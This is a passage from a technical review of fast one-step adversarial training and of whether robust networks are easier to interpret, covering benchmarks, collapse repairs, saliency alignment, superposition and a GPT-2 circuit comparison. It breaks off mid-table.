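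The outlier penalty uses only the weights and needs no extra pass. In a related experiment, it lengthened ordinary training from 15.4 to 15.5 minutes. The researchers had added a small pattern for each class to CIFAR-10 pictures, so that a network would learn the patterns instead of the pictures. With patterns of up to 6/255, the penalty raised ordinary training's accuracy on clean pictures from 10.1% to 86.5%. Since the penalty also worked against collapse in one-step training, this is some of the better evidence that the two problems share a mechanism. With patterns of up to 8/255, though, accuracy with the penalty reached only 46.6%.

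Pan's measurements suggest that removing a few weights would not be enough. Restoring the weight arrays that changed most during a collapse raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 4.3% to only 13.3%, and it had been 40.9% before the collapse. Pan concludes that the damage is spread across many shared features. The two studies used different budgets, so both conclusions could be correct for the collapses examined.

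### Images the network already gets wrong

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, examines which training images cause collapse. They split each batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct class and raised the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training tolerated larger perturbations to high-confidence images, but became prone to collapse when the low-confidence images, most of which the network misclassified, were perturbed more. This agrees with Pan's finding that images with small margins lose their robustness first.

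The repair gives each image its own perturbation limit, between 4/255 and 12/255, according to its confidence rank. It also adjusts the target labels for misclassified images and adds a consistency penalty. On CIFAR-10, it scored 60.4% under PGD-10, four points above the ten-step method LAS-AWP, but 48.1% under AutoAttack, below LAS-AWP's 49.5%.

These three explanations could all apply to the same collapse, because curvature concerns the loss around an image, a backdoor concerns what the network has learned, and drift concerns how the weights move. Finding out which comes first would require measuring all three in the same training runs.

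### Twenty-one methods under the same conditions

The FastAT Benchmark, published by Pan and Yao in April 2026, retrained 21 methods with shared code. It used ResNet-18 for both CIFAR datasets and a close variant, PreActResNet-18, for Tiny-ImageNet. Every run lasted 100 epochs and used no extra or synthetic images. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

The table lists accuracy under AutoAttack for some of the methods, and training time for CIFAR-10. "Smooth convergence" penalizes sudden changes in the loss. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations stored in earlier epochs and adds a consistency penalty.

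| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 time (seconds) | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| Random start | 43.09% | 1,902 | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| Free | 44.34% | 1,979 | 21.76% | 13.51% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Random start, smooth convergence | 48.64% | 1,824 | 26.20% | 18.74% |
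| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 2,647 | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| Plain PGD | 44.33% | 6,954 | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 | 26.90% | 19.77% |

NuAT is the most robust one-step method on CIFAR-10 but one of the worst on the other two datasets. ELLE, which penalises departures from a locally linear loss, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs, so a single run could have suggested that it was very robust or hardly robust at all.

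Some collapses also do not show up in the averages, because Pan and Yao tested the version of each network that had the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images during training, and that version often predates the collapse. Plain FGSM scores 37.28% in the table, but 0.00% on all four convolutional networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Teymourian and colleagues.

### Which multi-step baseline is fair?

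Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can "match or surpass" multi-step training with much less computation. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 methods that use less computation beat plain PGD, but none beats PGD with weight averaging.

The averaged version of PGD is almost certainly the fair comparison. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, yet they list PGD with averaging separately, six points above plain PGD. Their memory measurements suggest that only plain PGD was trained without averaging. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD used 1.30 GB, while averaged PGD, plain FGSM, random start and N-FGSM all used 1.39 GB. The same gap appears on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and is about what one or two extra copies of the weights would need. Pan's later paper also describes the benchmark's plain FGSM result as rescued by averaging.

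Averaging added only 1% to PGD's training time, so there is little reason to leave it out. The best one-step method is 0.4 points behind PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points behind on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET is 0.1 points ahead, which is within the variation between seeds. It is therefore reasonable to say that the best one-step methods match PGD, but they surpass it only when the baseline is weaker.

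A method that matches robust accuracy can also lose clean accuracy. LIET's clean accuracy is lower than averaged PGD's by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on Tiny-ImageNet and 7.2 on CIFAR-100. FGSM-PGI is more balanced on CIFAR-100, where it trails averaged PGD by 1.0 point in clean accuracy and 0.6 in robust accuracy. But storing its perturbations raised its memory use on Tiny-ImageNet to 18.6 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for averaged PGD.

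One-step training saves less time than the number of attack steps suggests. On CIFAR-10, LIET trained 2.7 times as fast as averaged PGD, and the fastest method in the benchmark, random start with smooth convergence, trained 3.9 times as fast. Testing with PGD would have given the wrong ranking. Under a 50-step PGD attack, LIET scored 55.97% and averaged PGD 54.17%, the reverse of their order under AutoAttack.

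### A comparison by another group

Chao Pan co-wrote both the benchmark and the paper that introduced LIET. Nothing in the results points to favouritism, and the code is public, but researchers usually know best how to tune their own method. Teymourian and colleagues provide a useful check, although they didn't test LIET or FGSM-PGI and have a preferred method of their own, SORA. They used the same budget of 8/255, tested more types of network, and kept SORA's settings fixed. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack over three seeds.

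| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 14.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.03% |
| GradAlign | 42.49% | 43.63% | 7.74% | 0.77% |
| N-FGSM | 43.96% | 45.26% | 23.74% | 1.90% |
| NuAT | 18.60% | 7.13% | 2.54% | 10.43% |
| SORA | 43.97% | 44.96% | 23.77% | 35.54% |
| PGD-2 | 42.24% | 42.69% | 22.29% | 40.84% |
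| PGD-10 | 46.46% | 47.17% | 25.20% | 50.70% |

PGD-10 is the most robust method in every column. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it leads N-FGSM by 2.5 points, close to averaged PGD's 2.7-point lead in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Plain PGD was 3.4 points behind N-FGSM in that benchmark, which is another sign that its result there was an outlier.

A repair that works on one network or dataset may fail on another. NuAT, the best one-step method on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, averages 18.60% here with the same type of network, and the large spread between its runs suggests that some collapsed. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM and GradAlign have almost no robustness. SORA does much better but is 15 points behind PGD-10 and 5 points behind PGD-2, which needs only one more pair of passes than SORA. On Tiny-ImageNet with WideResNet-28, SORA scored 14.3% and N-FGSM 16.6%, although Teymourian and colleagues describe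 SORA as the only fast method that consistently matches or beats the best.

The type of network matters too. With a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, plain FGSM did not collapse on CIFAR-10 and scored 21.9%, close to the 22.2% from PGD-2. On PathMNIST, the same transformer scored 8.0% with plain FGSM and 43.1% with PGD-2.

### Resetting the weights to their average

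Pan's repair uses the averaged weights because they often survive a collapse. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on the 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, the program replaces the current weights with the averaged ones and continues training.

The reset threshold can greatly affect the final network's robustness. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never dropped more than 6.5 points below its best, but in the first bad epoch of every collapse it dropped by at least 9.6 points. In one run, a threshold of 8 triggered the reset in time, and the final network scored 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, after the average had already deteriorated, and the final network scored 7.94%.

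A reset helps only if the average is still robust. With plain FGSM training, resetting brought the final accuracy to only 38.3%. Pan therefore combines it with a one-step method that uses two consistency penalties, one for each image and one for the whole batch, as in NuAT. A full run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of the faster methods and about 2 hours for PGD. Nearly all the extra time comes from the penalties. The PGD-10 check uses about 5% as much computation as training and was already part of the benchmark's procedure.

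| Dataset | Pan's method | LIET | PGD with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.45% | 49.99% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.15% | 26.64% | 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.47% | 19.88% | 19.77% |

These are the best AutoAttack results so far for a one-step method under the benchmark's conditions, with about half the computation of multi-step training. The reset contributed little to most of them, since it never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. The gains there came from choosing new penalty strengths for each dataset. At the strength that worked on CIFAR-10, the batch penalty reduced robust accuracy to 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan found better strengths by trying several and published the AutoAttack result for each. If Pan used those results to choose the strengths, the 0.25-point lead over averaged PGD on CIFAR-100 is probably overstated.

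The evidence that the reset prevents collapse is also thin. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it and none of four collapsed with it, but the reset was triggered in only one of them. The other run that had previously collapsed survived without a reset, probably because small changes to the program alter the random choices during training. The reset could not have rescued the original version of that run, because its accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while its robustness on the test set disappeared. Pan acknowledges this type of failure and calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate of up to 53%.

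Pan's experiments and the benchmark all use 18-layer networks and images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. Teymourian and colleagues tested the largest images in these comparisons, using ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. SORA scored 18.6% under AutoAttack, N-FGSM 15.5% and plain FGSM 0.0%, but each result comes from a single run, and the test included no multi-step network for comparison.

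## Tests of whether robust models are easier to interpret

The comparisons so far rank training methods by accuracy and compute, so interpretability has to be tested separately. These tests have to start with networks that are already robust, because a method that uses less compute can only preserve a benefit that full robust training provides. The evidence that robust networks are easier to interpret is good for the input gradients of image classifiers, mixed for internal features and limited for circuits.

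### Readable gradients in image classifiers

Tsipras and colleagues, who proved the theorem on clean accuracy, also compared the input gradients of ordinary and robust image classifiers in 2019. The gradients of ordinary networks usually look like static, but those of robust networks show parts of the picture, which they described as "significantly more human-aligned". They also found that a very large attack on a robust network produces a picture that resembles another class.

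*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 32/255, four times the usual one. Attacks on adversarially trained networks turned a cat into something like a dog and a truck into something like a car, while attacks on an ordinary network only added noise to the pictures.

Robust networks also seem easier to interpret internally. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis cite *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) for the finding that adversarially trained networks have neurons that match concepts people can understand.

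According to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found readable gradients without adversarial training, in networks that use randomized smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. Robustness itself therefore seems to make gradients readable, rather than the attacks used in adversarial training. A weakness of most of this early evidence is that researchers judged the gradients by eye.

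### Why a robust linear model has an aligned gradient

For a linear classifier, the connection follows from geometry. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, consider a classifier that computes the score ⟨x, w⟩, the sum of the inputs x weighted by w, and answers "yes" when the score is positive. Moving the input a Euclidean distance t directly against the weights lowers the score by t·‖w‖, and any other direction lowers it more slowly. The distance to the decision boundary, where the score is zero, is therefore

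ρ(x) = |⟨x, w⟩| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between x and w. The input gradient of the score is w itself, so θ is also the angle between the picture and its saliency map. If the length of the picture is fixed, the distance to the boundary can only grow if the gradient becomes more like the picture, or more like its negative. Etmann and colleagues call the expression |⟨x, gradient⟩| / ‖gradient‖ the alignment. In this model it equals the distance exactly.

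The two-input model with weights (2, −1) has a score of 0.7 on the input (0.6, 0.5). The input is 0.31 from the boundary, and the angle between it and the gradient is 66 degrees. The single step of adversarial training that changed the weights to (2.16, −0.56) raises the distance to 0.46 and narrows the angle to 54 degrees. The largest possible distance is 0.78, the length of the input, which occurs only when the weights point in the same direction as the input.

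A constant b added to the score breaks the exact match, because the distance becomes |⟨x, w⟩ + b| / ‖w‖. Deep networks contain many such constants, called biases. For networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, Etmann and colleagues prove that

score = ⟨x, input gradient of the score⟩ + β

where β collects the effects of all the biases. Without biases, doubling the input would double every score, and the linear result would hold for a local estimate of the distance to the boundary. With biases, the estimated distance can exceed the alignment by an amount that depends on β.

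Etmann and colleagues tested this in practice by training 16 networks on MNIST and seven on ImageNet. They varied the networks' robustness by penalising large loss gradients, without using any attack. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. Across individual pictures, distance and alignment were closely correlated on MNIST but had no visible correlation on ImageNet. A clear saliency map for one photograph therefore doesn't indicate that the network is robust on that photograph.

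This alignment measures how closely the gradient resembles the image, which is not quite the same as interpretability. A black pixel in an MNIST digit has the value zero, so it adds nothing to ⟨x, gradient⟩ even if the network relies on the absence of a stroke there. The alignment also depends on how the pixel values are stored, such as whether they have all been shifted by a constant.

### Sensitivity to changes that real pictures never show

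Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require the network to be nearly linear. It relies on the idea, familiar from Bubeck and Sellke's bound, that natural pictures lie near a thin surface, or manifold. A small change to a picture has one component along this surface, towards other natural-looking pictures, and another that points off it. The input gradient can be split in the same way.

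Each component of the gradient determines the network's sensitivity to one kind of change. Small random noise u changes an output f by about ⟨∇f, u⟩, so the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. The off-manifold part of the noise interacts only with the off-manifold part of the gradient, which gives

(squared change from off-manifold noise) / (squared change from all noise) = ‖∇f off the manifold‖² / ‖∇f‖²

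Suppose the gradient has a length of 3 along the surface and 4 away from it. Off-manifold noise then causes 16/25, or 64%, of the squared change, and most of the saliency map consists of patterns that no natural picture contains. If training shrinks the length away from the surface to 1 and leaves the length along it at 3, the share drops to 10%, and the map mostly shows differences between natural pictures.

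Methods for making networks robust do not distinguish between on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivity, so it isn't obvious why they would have this effect. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the rest of the training loss. A network needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell the classes apart, so reducing it makes classification worse, while off-manifold sensitivity can shrink without harming classification. They prove this for linear models but have only experimental evidence for deep networks.

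They also prove that the best possible classifier, which uses the exact probability of each picture given each class, has zero gradient wherever the picture contains no information about the class. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same backgrounds, for example, the gradient covers only the animal. But if the backgrounds differ between classes, they are evidence of the class, and even this classifier's gradient can cover the whole picture.

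Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including PGD training, at many strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate the manifold. They measured the perceptual similarity between the network's gradient and a diffusion model's gradient, rather than judging by eye. The diffusion model's gradient describes how to make a picture more typical of its class.

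All the methods produced the same three stages as training put more weight on robustness. In the first, which Srinivas and colleagues call weak robustness, the networks were accurate but reacted more to noise off the manifold than to noise along it, and their gradients were unreadable. In the second, called Bayes-aligned robustness after the Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier, off-manifold sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the manifold hardly changed, and the gradients came closest to the diffusion model's. In the third, called excessive robustness, the networks stopped reacting to changes along the manifold too, accuracy fell steeply, and the gradients became less readable again.

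The most robust network is therefore not necessarily the most interpretable one. However, the similarity score is limited because it relies on a diffusion model's gradient, which describes what a typical cat looks like, whereas a classifier only needs the features that distinguish a cat from the other classes. Srinivas and colleagues used the diffusion model because nobody has access to the best possible classifier.

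### How large a budget aligned gradients need

If the best gradients appear at moderate robustness, training with a small perturbation budget might be enough to produce them. Aggarwal and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with four ℓ∞ budgets and tested each network with a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.00% |
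| 1/255 | 90.95% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 47.37% |

Aggarwal and colleagues judged by eye that the gradients of all four adversarially trained networks resembled the pictures, including the one with 4.53% robust accuracy. Their ordinary network is rather weak, since the undefended network of Shafahi and colleagues reached 95.01% clean accuracy. Comparison with a better-trained ordinary network might have shown that adversarial training at the small budgets loses some clean accuracy.

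Someone who wants readable gradients and doesn't need much robustness can apparently avoid most of the loss in clean accuracy by training with a smaller perturbation budget, although this doesn't save computation by itself.

### Does a readable gradient explain the decision?

A saliency map can look convincing and still be a poor explanation. Srinivas and colleagues cite earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues, in which some explanation methods produced striking maps that did not depend on the model's behaviour. The plain input gradient avoids this failure because it correctly gives the effect of a tiny change to each pixel. However, an explanation usually has to cover larger changes, such as removing an object, and the gradient may be a poor guide to those. A map's resemblance to the picture is also weak evidence that it is a good explanation, because an exact copy of the picture would get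 the highest possible alignment score without showing which parts mattered to the model.

A fairer test uses images where the researchers know which parts matter. Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distraction, then put noise on either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. The difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network, as expected if its answer depends on the digit.

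Aggarwal and colleagues used heat maps from ResNet-50 networks to draw a box around the bird in each photograph. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half the total area the two boxes covered. The ordinary network located 60.4% of the birds, and the network trained with the smallest budget located 77.9%. With a budget four times as large, it located 69.9%, and classification accuracy fell from 78.7% to 70.0%. This again favours moderate robustness, although finding the bird is only part of explaining why the network chose a particular species.

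*Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Senthilkumar, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, measures interpretability through counterfactuals. A counterfactual is an input changed so that the network classifies it differently, such as a 3 altered until the network classifies it as an 8. If the result looks like a real 8, the network has presumably learned something sensible about 8s.

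Senthilkumar generated two kinds of input. The search for the first kind stopped as soon as the network gave the new class a probability above one half, which tests the decision boundary. The search for the second continued until the input matched what the network had learned about the class almost as closely as possible. The score is the average distance between the generated inputs and real examples of the new class, so lower is better. The networks had one small hidden layer and were trained either normally or against PGD attacks with budgets of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3. The datasets were MNIST and California Housing, a table with eight numbers about the housing in each district.

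| Dataset and training | Accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.2 | Distance at the boundary | Distance inside the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.05 | 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 29.8% | 0.411 | 0.236 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, ordinary | 21.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| Housing, ε = 0.05 | 35.0% | 1.390 | 2.632 |
| Housing, ε = 0.1 | 57.2% | 1.224 | 2.884 |
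| Housing, ε = 0.3 | 64.7% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

On MNIST, robust networks produced more realistic counterfactuals of both kinds, and the gain was much larger for those inside the class. The weakest training gave about three-quarters of that larger gain, although the resulting network resisted the test attack on only 6.2% of digits. This agrees with what Aggarwal and colleagues saw in the gradients, and it doesn't depend on anyone judging by eye.

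The housing results are worse. The robust networks did better at the boundary, but their counterfactuals inside the class were 12% to 22% further from real examples than the ordinary network's. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the network's representation of each class away from the data. A small change to every pixel leaves a digit recognisable, but a change of the same size to a district's income or location can describe a different kind of district. Consistent with this, clean accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.1% on the housing data with the largest budget, and only from 98.1% to 96.9% on MNIST. Senthilkumar tested one small network design per dataset, and straight-line distance may be a poor measure for a table whose columns mean different things. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the benefits found with images extend to other data.

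### Features that a small change can reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because ordinary networks rely heavily on non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the class well on clean pictures but stop doing so after a small perturbation. The many weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' accuracy theorem behave this way. People don't notice such patterns, so a gradient made up mostly of them looks like noise.

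One of their experiments supports this. They perturbed each training picture so that a network mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the pictures look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained on them classified clean pictures correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify cats, even though people can't see them.

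On this account, adversarial training makes gradients readable by making non-robust features useless, which leaves the network with patterns that people can also see. The account does not explain how the network represents either kind of feature.

### Less superposition in robust networks

Gorton and Lewis connect robustness to superposition, the overlap between features that makes neurons hard to read. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each is rarer, so Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition by training 30 networks on features present between 10% and 100% of the time. Vulnerability to attack generally rose with superposition.

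In a test of the reverse direction, networks trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on the same kind of data. In one closely examined pair, the average interference between features was about half as large in the robust network. But the robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Vulnerability also dipped when features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

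Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a substitute. They took ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and allowed the autoencoders 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time. The error was smaller for more robust networks. Less superposition would explain this, and Gorton and Lewis had no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much.

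They also counted active features under attack. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks exploit many small interferences. But FGSM, which also fools most undefended networks, raised it only to 128, so attacks can probably succeed without a large increase in active features at that stage.

If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a network that gives it up to become robust must either store fewer features or be larger. Faster attacks for adversarial training would not remove this tradeoff.

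*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability. The researchers trained small networks to classify inputs through a narrow layer. When the layer had a third as many dimensions as there were classes, they could calculate the best attack from the interference between the classes, and PGD found nearly the same attack (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When the layer had one dimension per class, the network kept the classes separate, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

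Image classifiers fit the theory less well as the layer gets wider. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the interference pattern and the actual attacks was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded in the wider network, so interference between classes in that layer can't be the only cause. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They did not test how adversarial training changes superposition.

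### Which features a robust network drops

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combines the two explanations by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. To test this, Elimadi used the same toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but decided in advance which features were robust. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and those of the other 70 by 0.2, which made the 70 easy for an attacker to overwrite.

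The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 features at all four levels of rarity tested. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels, where features were absent 88% or 90% of the time.

However, the chosen numbers almost guarantee this result. The attacker's budget is a tenth of the average input length. When features are absent 90% of the time, about three of the large features are active at once, so an input has a length of about 9 and the budget is about 0.9. A small feature never exceeds 0.2. If the network stores it, an attacker can create a false value more than four times that maximum, which could add up to about 0.8 to the squared error. Ignoring the feature never adds more than 0.04, so any network trained against this attack should drop it.

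The experiment confirms that adversarial training removes features when an attacker can easily fake them, but it can't show that the features dropped by real image classifiers are the ones Ilyas and colleagues described. Elimadi calls the set-up an approximation because the toy network reconstructs numbers and doesn't classify anything. The result also depends on how rare the features are. When all features had equal size, both networks stored every feature once features were absent at least 98% of the time.

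### When robust training adds features

Bereska and colleagues found that real networks sometimes do the opposite. They count features by how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity is spread among them. If pᵢ is the share of the total activity that belongs to feature i, the effective number of features is

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ )

If four features have equal shares of the activity, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

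Bereska and colleagues trained networks of different sizes with PGD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of features by up to 100%. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. Adding units had the opposite effect from adding classes. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. The researchers conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it doesn't.

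Differences in spare capacity could explain why Bereska and colleagues got different results from Gorton and Lewis, although both groups studied ResNet-18. Bereska and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features in early layers by up to half but increased the number in the deepest layers up to fourfold. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and leaves the network far less spare capacity. The two groups measured different things, so this explanation remains untested.

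Some of the increase may also come from how Bereska and colleagues measured it. They calculated the trends from clean and attacked pictures combined, and attacked pictures can activate more features. They also trained with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If these are ℓ∞ budgets, even the smallest is three times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and such networks could be in the range that Srinivas and colleagues call excessive. All the counts also depend on the quality of the autoencoders, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using the counts only for comparisons.

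If robust networks can have both readable gradients and more features, then having fewer features can't be the general reason they are easier to interpret. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training might replace unreadable shortcuts with a richer set of features that people recognise. Testing this would require examining the features as well as counting them.

### A matched comparison in GPT-2 Small

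Elimadi's study of GPT-2 Small tests whether simpler features also mean smaller circuits. Two copies of the model started from the same published weights and trained on the same billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, in the same order. For one copy, half of the loss came from attacked text. In ten steps, the attack shifted the vector (list of numbers) that represents each token by up to 10% of the average vector's length. After training, the same attack raised the ordinary copy's loss by 1.64 and the robust copy's by 0.36.

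The main task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Both copies got more than 99% right, so any difference in their circuits is not simply due to a difference in skill at this task.

The robust copy had 26% fewer active sparse-autoencoder features at the relevant words. A person would have to inspect 276 features instead of 343, or 20% fewer, to account for 90% of the features' estimated influence on the answer. The robust copy had fewer features with all three random seeds for the autoencoders. Its activations were also more concentrated in a few directions, which suggests a simpler representation and can be measured without an autoencoder. This concentration supports the feature counts, but it is also the alternative explanation for the lower autoencoder errors that Gorton and Lewis found.

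For the circuits, Elimadi ranked the model's 32,491 connections by estimated importance, kept only the top ones, and gave the rest the values they would have had with the two names swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that remains, where 0% matches its behaviour on the swapped sentence and 100% matches the full model.

| Connections kept | Faithfulness, ordinary copy | Faithfulness, robust copy |
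|---|---|---|
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

In the table, the ordinary copy needs fewer connections than the robust copy at 70% faithfulness (512 compared with 1,000), and the two tie at 85%. The robust copy needs a quarter as many connections as the ordinary copy at 90%, and an eighth as many at 95% (2,000 compared with 16,000).

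The fourfold difference at 90% faithfulness overstates how far apart the copies are. With 1,000 connections, the ordinary copy's faithfulness is 87% and the robust copy's is 91%, but the ordinary copy needs up to 3,000 more connections to gain three points. Elimadi also tested only certain sizes, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 8. The difference at 95% is more substantial, since the ordinary copy needs about half of all its connections and the robust copy about 6%. But the robust copy's faithfulness falls from 97% to 92% when its circuit grows from 2,000 to 4,000 connections, so the ranking doesn't reliably put the most useful connections first.

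The pattern held in further training runs. Elimadi trained six adversarial copies with different settings, and all of them needed fewer connections than the ordinary copy at 90% and 95%. In a new pair of models trained on another collection of web text, the adversarial model needed 1,000 connections at 90% and 2,000 at 95%, while the ordinary model needed 4,000 and 8,000. However, there was only one ordinary copy for each collection, and nobody knows how much circuit size would vary between ordinary copies trained with different random seeds. All the circuit measurements also use the same 200 sentences, with no repeated sampling to estimate the error.

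The robust copy lost ability on a second task, Greater-Than. The model reads a sentence about an event that began in, say, 1732, and has to complete the year in which it ended. The score is the probability it gives to years after 32 minus the probability of the rest. The original model scored 0.706, the ordinary copy 0.671 and the robust copy 0.442. The robust copy again had fewer active features, 360 against 563, but this may be because it was worse at the task.

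The circuit results for Greater-Than are also weaker. At 95% faithfulness, the robust copy needed 2,000 connections and the ordinary copy 8,000, but at 90% both needed 256. Elimadi doesn't count this task as a fair test because the two copies don't perform it equally well. The only matched evidence on circuit size therefore comes from the sentence-completion task, with one small model of 124 million weights and one type of attack.

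## Tests of whether cheaper training keeps the interpretability

Nearly all the evidence that adversarial training makes networks easier to interpret comes from multi-step training. A network trained with an attack that takes less compute could have similar robust accuracy but rely on different features. Few researchers have tested whether this happens. The most direct comparison is still a 2020 study by Goodwin and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which examined the features of networks trained with one-step attacks, 7-step attacks, and no attacks.

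### A one-step attack under the Euclidean norm

The fast method of Wong and colleagues limits perturbations by the ℓ∞ norm. Goodwin and colleagues adapted it to the ℓ2 norm, which earlier work had linked to features that people recognise. For each picture x, the program does the following:

1. It picks a perturbation δ at random from all those with a Euclidean length of at most ε.
2. It computes the input gradient g at x + δ, which takes one forward and one backward pass.
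3. It adds 1.5ε · g / ‖g‖₂ to δ, a step of length 1.5ε in the direction of the gradient.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, it shrinks δ to length ε.
5. It clips δ so that every pixel value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

The program then updates the weights on the attacked batch.

The random start weakens the attack a little. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface, so the starting perturbation has a length of almost exactly ε. It is also nearly perpendicular to the gradient. After a step of 1.5ε along the gradient, δ has a length of about √(1² + 1.5²) · ε, or 1.80ε. Shrinking it back to length ε leaves 0.83ε along the gradient. If the loss were linear, the attack would raise it by 83% of the largest possible increase.

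Goodwin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1, twice the usual ℓ2 budget, and on Restricted ImageNet with ε = 3. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into broad ones such as dog, bird and fish, and has 257,735 training pictures. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 3, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture, changes each pixel value by only about 2/255.

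| Training | CIFAR-10, 2 GPUs | CIFAR-10, 8 GPUs | Restricted ImageNet, 2 GPUs | Restricted ImageNet, 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
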